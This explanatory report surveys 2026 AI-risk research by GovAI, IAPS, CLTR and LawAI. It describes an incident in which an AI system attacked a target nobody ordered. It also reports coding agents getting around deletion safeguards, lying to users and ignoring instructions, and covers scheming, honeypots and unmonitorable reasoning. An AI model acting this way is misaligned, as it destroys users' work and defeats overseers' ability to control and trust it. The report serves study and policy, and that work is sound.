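In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti applied a similar method to economic damage. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They studied worms that destroy or lock up data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

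Their model combines how many attackers can launch such a worm, how willing they are to do it, and how much damage it would do. They sort attackers into five levels, from about a million hobbyists to around five leading states. Halstead and Righetti argue that most attackers are held back by the difficulty of developing "elite exploits", rare pieces of attack code that work on widely used software without the victim doing anything.

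They support this with historical evidence. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it too hard, so plenty of people were willing to do it. In 2017 someone leaked advanced exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and both of that year's major worm attacks followed within two months. This is good evidence that attackers had been lacking the exploits, but two attacks after a single leak are weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen if many more people had exploits like these.

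Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The survey was a pilot, and 17 to 21 people answered each round.

In the risk model, the extra damage from the first major worm attack was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Respondents broadly agreed on the scale of the risk but not on what produced it, and they differed most over how willing states would be to attack and how capable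 mid-level attackers were.

They also disagreed about safeguards. Companies could keep control of their models and block dangerous requests, or they could give trusted defenders the unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either option would reduce the risk, but respondents differed widely on how much. They noted that blocking requests would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some argued that the eventual public release would undo much of the benefit. The study therefore supports testing for this ability more strongly than it supports choosing one safeguard over the other.

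The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti didn't think it had met their bar, partly because no version without strong safeguards was public, but they called the forecasts conservative. GovAI also reports that models had already passed thresholds that experts in the biology survey didn't expect until after 2030. Both cases are a reason to distrust the dates experts predict, but the damage estimates don't depend on those dates, because respondents assumed that AI had the ability.

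The team published two other cyber studies in 2026. In March, Kamile Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti released a technical report on the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which provides a baseline for judging how much AI might add to it. In July, Matthew van der Merwe examined whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. He defined such an attack as one causing a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be some 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

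### Cost-benefit analysis and its limits

Halstead's staff profile lists cost-benefit analysis in AI policy as a research interest. He doesn't appear to have published a full argument for it, but the worm study contains part of one. He and Righetti argue that without estimates of harm, companies and governments can't tell which test results should worry them or how strongly to respond. They think explicit numbers, even very uncertain ones, are better than "relying on intuition alone". Righetti similarly wrote in the bioterrorism report that a simple model lets people find and dispute the assumptions behind a conclusion.

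GovAI states in both reports that the views are the authors' and don't represent the organization's position, so it would be wrong to say that GovAI puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% a year. GovAI has endorsed the method more than the results, since it pays for the team and says it wants to establish AI threat modelling as a field.

The philosophers Shulman and Thornley, who had no part in the GovAI reports, make a broader case for cost-benefit analysis. *Longtermism's Limited Role* argues that it already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The economist Charles Jones similarly told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. A think tank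 with longtermist roots can use such arguments to persuade officials who don't share its philosophy, though Halstead hasn't said that this is why the method interests him.

GovAI's two main studies estimate the harm that AI misuse could do, but a government deciding on a safeguard would also need to know how expensive it is and how much useful research it would block. Someone must also decide how much risk is too much, a question that Halstead and Righetti leave to later work. They point out that California's law sets its threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

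Both studies compare a future AI system with a baseline in which AI gets no better. A company could instead compare each new model with those its rivals have already released, and conclude every time that the model adds very little risk. In GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anderljung, Freund and three colleagues warned that such comparisons could weaken safety standards, either suddenly or through small steps that nobody notices.

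The most obvious weaknesses are small samples and guessed inputs. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this and ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude guides. The bioterrorism estimate may not be accurate even to that degree, since Righetti's range for attacks with AI's help runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A policymaker who remembers only the 12,000 figure will be more confident than the evidence allows. The models are more useful for identifying which guesses matter, such as whether AI would make more people willing to attack, than for predicting the number of deaths.

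A harder problem is that both models start with a person or a state that wants to do harm, so neither covers an AI system that escapes human control and causes harm by itself. The worm study also leaves out worms that could rewrite their own code after release. Jones's argument suggests that cost-benefit analysis can include such risks if someone supplies a probability. But Righetti could count graduates and study past terrorists, and nobody has comparable records for loss of control. If governments come to fund protection only against dangers with numerical estimates, they could neglect loss of control because it is the hardest to estimate.

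## 2025 and 2026 at IAPS, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and LawAI

IAPS and CLTR both spent much of 2026 working on AI systems that escape human control, the danger missing from GovAI's estimates. LawAI has concentrated on the related problem of AI agents that do illegal things because their users want them to.

### How IAPS chooses its topics

Peter Wildeford guides long-term priorities at IAPS, but researchers have considerable say over individual projects. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, the institute described a mix of long studies and quick responses to outside requests, with most researchers running their own projects. It wanted people who could start from a threat and work back to a policy that would reduce it. It also valued fluency in AI governance and technical safety above a background in national security, which is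 a little surprising for a team whose research director, Brianna Rosen, spent more than a decade in the US government. The advertisement also mentions work on "pacing", presumably the speed of AI development, although this isn't one of the team's three official workstreams.

The compute policy team studies how to enforce US export controls, including through mechanisms built into the chips, according to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. In 2026 IAPS urged the US government to ban remote access to controlled chips, stop smuggling to China, limit export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and work with allies to tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Remote access matters because Chinese developers already rent frontier-scale American computing power from cloud companies outside China, which lets them use chips without importing them.

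The international strategy team follows competition between the United States and China and the growth of government AI institutes. In a 2026 report, IAPS proposed a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI risks and incidents, drawing on an existing forum where their militaries discuss safety at sea. The two governments later agreed to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, though this does not show that IAPS caused the agreement. IAPS followed with a memo on how to run the notification channel, including a standard text form, a list of people to notify and examples of when to use it.

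### Rosen on autonomous hackers

Rosen has written mostly about AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In March 2026 she, Jam Kraprayoon and five others published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. They reserve the term for agents that can run operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. One such operation was the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence stole the security clearance files of millions of people.

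The next month, Rosen and Kraprayoon made the argument to a wider audience in *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an article in Foreign Affairs. They argue that human limitations have so far constrained cyberattacks. Attackers spend months looking for weaknesses, then have to stay hidden while they decide whether further access is worth the risk of discovery. AI agents can already do in minutes what would take an expert hours, and they could soon run whole campaigns with little supervision. Operators would be tempted to give them more independence as they became more reliable.

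The second half of the argument is that an agent built to evade a defender's attempts to stop it may also be hard for its owner to stop. Rosen and Kraprayoon point out that much simpler code has already done damage its makers presumably didn't want. For example, Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine also hit companies in Russia.

Their case depends heavily on skilled labour being the main constraint on attackers. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on the March report, cites some evidence for this. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Russia used up the tools it had prepared. GovAI's study of computer worms instead treats rare attack code as the main bottleneck. Both accounts may be right, because a worm needs excellent code once and then spreads by itself, while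 an espionage campaign needs somebody to make decisions for months.

In March, Rosen and her colleagues thought agents meeting their definition might be technically possible before 2030. They called self-sustaining rogue agents more speculative than the other risks they described. Soon afterward, in what IAPS calls the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, an AI system acted against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. IAPS described it as the first known case of its kind and a "warning shot". The incident made part of the risk less speculative by showing that an agent can launch an attack nobody ordered, though it did not show that one could pay for its own computing power or resist a determined effort to shut it down.

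The March report team don't expect governments to ban these agents, because the military incentives are too strong. In Just Security, they instead ask states to promise not to use them against nuclear command systems. They also want the United States to require senior approval and a written risk assessment for dangerous operations, much as it does for covert action. The promises would be hard to verify, since a state could deny that an agent was its own or that anyone had ordered the attack. The approval rule is more practical because a government can apply it to its own agencies without a treaty.

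### What IAPS asked of the White House

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release its Mythos Preview model publicly because of its hacking abilities. The following month, in *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino gave the White House ten recommendations. Christopher Covino had also worked on the March report, and Rosen's profile at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government credits a third author, Joe O'Brien. The recommendations fall into four groups:

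- To protect American models, agencies would write security standards for AI data centres and help companies detect intruders. Intelligence agencies would track foreign AI progress and agree in advance which warning signs should trigger a response.
- To strengthen defences, the government would use AI to look for weaknesses in federal networks. Companies would share information about hostile agents and voluntarily reserve some computing power for safety and security research.
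- To follow the risks, one intelligence office would collect reports and pass them to defenders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would negotiate access to models that companies use only internally. Federal agencies would give each of their AI agents an identifier, and the government would accredit outside auditors.
- To prepare for emergencies, the government would recruit a reserve of experts with security clearance and create a council to call on them. Congress would give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year.

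Most of these would have been fairly cheap and quick, which suited a White House that was already considering executive action. But much depends on companies' goodwill. Rosen and Covino warn that testing of internal models is "voluntary and uneven", yet they propose that CAISI negotiate more voluntary agreements. Their nearest proposal to compulsion is that regulators or government buyers might require accredited audits, which is much weaker than the licences Markus Anderljung wanted in 2023.

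They also estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If so, defenders had less than a year before a rival state had a model like Mythos. They had to fix the weaknesses such a model could find before then, and slow negotiations with companies would use up part of that time.

IAPS also published a 2026 report on contracts for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators are a weak check if the company controls what they may see or publish. Another IAPS report from that year proposes "honeypots", decoys placed in a computer system to catch AI agents doing things they shouldn't.

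### CLTR after Whittlestone

Jess Whittlestone was one of CLTR's first two hires. CLTR announced her appointment in December 2021, and she built up its AI work as Head of AI Policy. She had studied mathematics and philosophy, earned a doctorate in behavioural science and worked at two Cambridge research centres.

When TIME profiled her in 2023, she hoped to be someone who took extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest that come with working for an AI company. She was "somewhat skeptical" of companies' claims that great benefits would come soon. She wanted governments to go beyond voluntary commitments, which she called "pinky promises". She was independent in that no AI company employed her, but she had worked on safety policy with leading AI companies, and company staff were among her co-authors on the white paper on frontier AI.

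Whittlestone was also unusual in worrying that her own subject was getting too much attention. She told TIME that officials were starting to neglect more diffuse harms, such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. CLTR still included these harms among its focus areas in March 2026. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of CLTR's page on the subject, lists "chronic and societal AI risks" alongside areas such as regulation, misuse, companies' risk management and how the UK government coordinates its response.

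Whittlestone, now a Senior Adviser, doesn't seem to have handed over directly to Hamish Hobbs, because TIME described Tommy Shaffer Shane as CLTR's director of AI policy when it reported on the think tank's emergency plans in 2025. Shaffer Shane came from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has written much of CLTR's work on AI incidents. Hobbs has been a policy adviser in several governments, according to his OECD profile.

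### From reporting incidents to looking for them

CLTR's approach to incidents started with *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide it published with the Alan Turing Institute. Janjeva, Mulani and three colleagues, including Whittlestone, sorted risks by when they arise, from a system's design and training to its first use and its longer-term spread through society. They thought policymakers should tackle each risk as close to its source as possible, and they wanted companies to tell regulators more about their models. They also asked for "red lines" to keep autonomous agents out of critical systems such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and for a systematic way to collect and analyse AI incidents.

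Shaffer Shane turned the last idea into a detailed proposal, *AI incident reporting*, in 2024. He noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that his old department had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Aviation and medicine have long had authorities that collect and investigate incident reports. He suggested that the government first report failures of AI in its own public services, then ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and perhaps set up a trial database.

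The government had not passed a general AI law by September 2025, when CLTR published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. In it, Shaffer Shane argued for new powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. He told TIME that without these powers, officials would be "scrambling to find levers" if something went badly wrong.

By then CLTR had decided to look for incidents itself. Its Loss of Control Observatory, announced in February 2026, searches public posts for signs of AI systems misbehaving. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds the observatory, so the government is paying for part of what Shaffer Shane had asked it to set up, though companies and public bodies don't have to report anything to the observatory.

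In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend. Laboratory tests have found signs of it, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and critics say some experiments practically encourage bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted evidence from ordinary use of AI.

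The researchers collected over 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, as screenshots or public links, between October 2025 and March 2026. They filtered these, scored each on a nine-point scale, kept those that scored at least five and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. In some, coding agents got around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and users lost important work. The researchers found no catastrophic cases, but did find systems lying to users and ignoring direct instructions.

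Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so public interest is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The increase could simply reflect people using many more agents and giving them more to do. Without knowing how many tasks agents carried out, nobody can tell whether each agent was becoming less trustworthy.

The count also includes behaviour that isn't scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include this as "scheming-related" because it might be a step towards scheming. People can also fake screenshots, and X users aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. But most people never post about their agents' failures, so the true number of incidents is probably far higher than 698.

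In July 2026 the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The observatory called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. That would address the biggest gap in its data, the number of tasks agents perform, which companies know. The figures also appeared in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident database built from news coverage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had criticized that kind of database for missing technical failures that don't make the news.

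### LawAI's mix of urgent and speculative work

Unlike Whittlestone, who avoided working for AI companies, Cullen O'Keefe came to LawAI from OpenAI, where he had led the Policy Frontiers team. His team at LawAI, Legal Frontiers, works on ideas that may not be useful for years. Of the other two teams, one covers US law and policy and the other covers EU law.

LawAI says it talks often with decision-makers to find out what they need, but also invests in subjects before they become "hot topics", even if that means passing up small wins. Its work on federal preemption is an example of the practical side. Some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI while sparing "generally applicable" laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* points out that experts disagree about what that phrase means, so it's often unclear which state laws a given bill would leave standing.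 The EU team works on how officials will enforce the AI Act, and in April 2026 LawAI announced a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

### Law-following AI

The best-known idea from Legal Frontiers is law-following AI. In a May 2025 article, O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

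1. AI companies are trying to build agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts.
2. People use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, so these agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.
3. An agent trained only to be loyal would do such things on request, like a henchman with no fear of prison.
4. Punishing the user afterwards won't always prevent the harm, especially when the user is powerful or hard to catch.
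5. Current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer have to translate each law into code.

They conclude that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders. The agents would follow a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. The law would also impose duties directly on the agents, and could do so without giving them rights.

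Suppose the US tax authority uses an AI agent to select and open audits, and a White House aide tells it to audit 500 of the president's critics. Federal law forbids White House staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and punishing people for political speech would probably violate the First Amendment. In an office run by people, the aide would need many employees to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. An agent that simply obeyed could open all 500 audits overnight, while a law-following agent would refuse and carry on with its lawful work. Whether it should also report the aide is a harder question, because an agent that reports people can do serious harm when it is wrong.

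One objection is that much of the law is vague. Lawyers often disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and an agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be useless. One answer is to have the agent concentrate on serious and fairly clear violations and ask a human lawyer about the rest. This works well for fraud or hacking, but less well for constitutional law, much of which consists of broad phrases such as "unreasonable searches". That weakness matters because government is where O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to obey the law.

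Some laws are also unjust. An agent that followed the law in a dictatorship could help to persecute people, and even in a democracy it couldn't join civil disobedience. Supporters can reply that obeying the law is a minimum, and developers could still train an agent to refuse orders that are legal but cruel. This helps when the law permits something wrong, but not when the law requires it. The proposal therefore depends on a country having reasonably decent laws, though an agent that obeys any order would be no safer under a dictator.

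Who decides what the law means is a harder question. In the audit case, government lawyers might write an opinion saying that the order is legal. If the agent accepts it, the safeguard fails when it matters most. If the agent rejects it, the company that trained the agent gains a say over an elected government. Courts would normally decide, but they can take months. Perhaps the best compromise is for the agent to refuse actions that are hard to reverse until a court has ruled, and to comply with the rest. Even then, someone has to decide in advance which actions are hard to reverse.

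LawAI has kept developing the idea. Its *Research* page lists an article on treaty-following AI from December 2025 and another on how to count AI agents from February 2026. Counting matters because a law that imposes duties on an agent needs a way to tell one agent from another when thousands of copies run at once.

### Chips for Peace and O'Keefe's recent work

O'Keefe's 2024 AI proposal, "Chips for Peace", draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies make three linked commitments. They would regulate their own frontier AI companies, share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the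 arrangement.

Without the sharing, O'Keefe's plan would be a club of rich countries protecting their lead. The sharing is also the easiest part to drop, because it costs money and brings few votes at home. IAPS's 2026 chip memo resembles the plan's export controls without the offer meant to go with them. China would probably see the controls as an attempt to hold it back, with or without the offer.

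In 2026 O'Keefe turned to how the US government uses AI. In May he and LawAI published a research agenda on AI in the executive branch and the rule of law, along with a commentary called "Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments". The title borrows the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's power to approve treaties and senior appointments. If an AI system does the work of thousands of officials, there is a fair case for Congress to have some say before the president puts it in charge of anything important. But Congress moves slowly, and a system could be out of date by the time senators voted on it.

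The most recent commentary LawAI lists for him is "Suspicious Minds: Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability", from November. Unmonitorable AI is a direct problem for law-following AI, because quiet lawbreaking, unlike a refusal, is hard to see. Developers can now often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. IAPS warned in 2026 that developers may be losing this ability and proposed that they regularly publish measures of how well the method still works.
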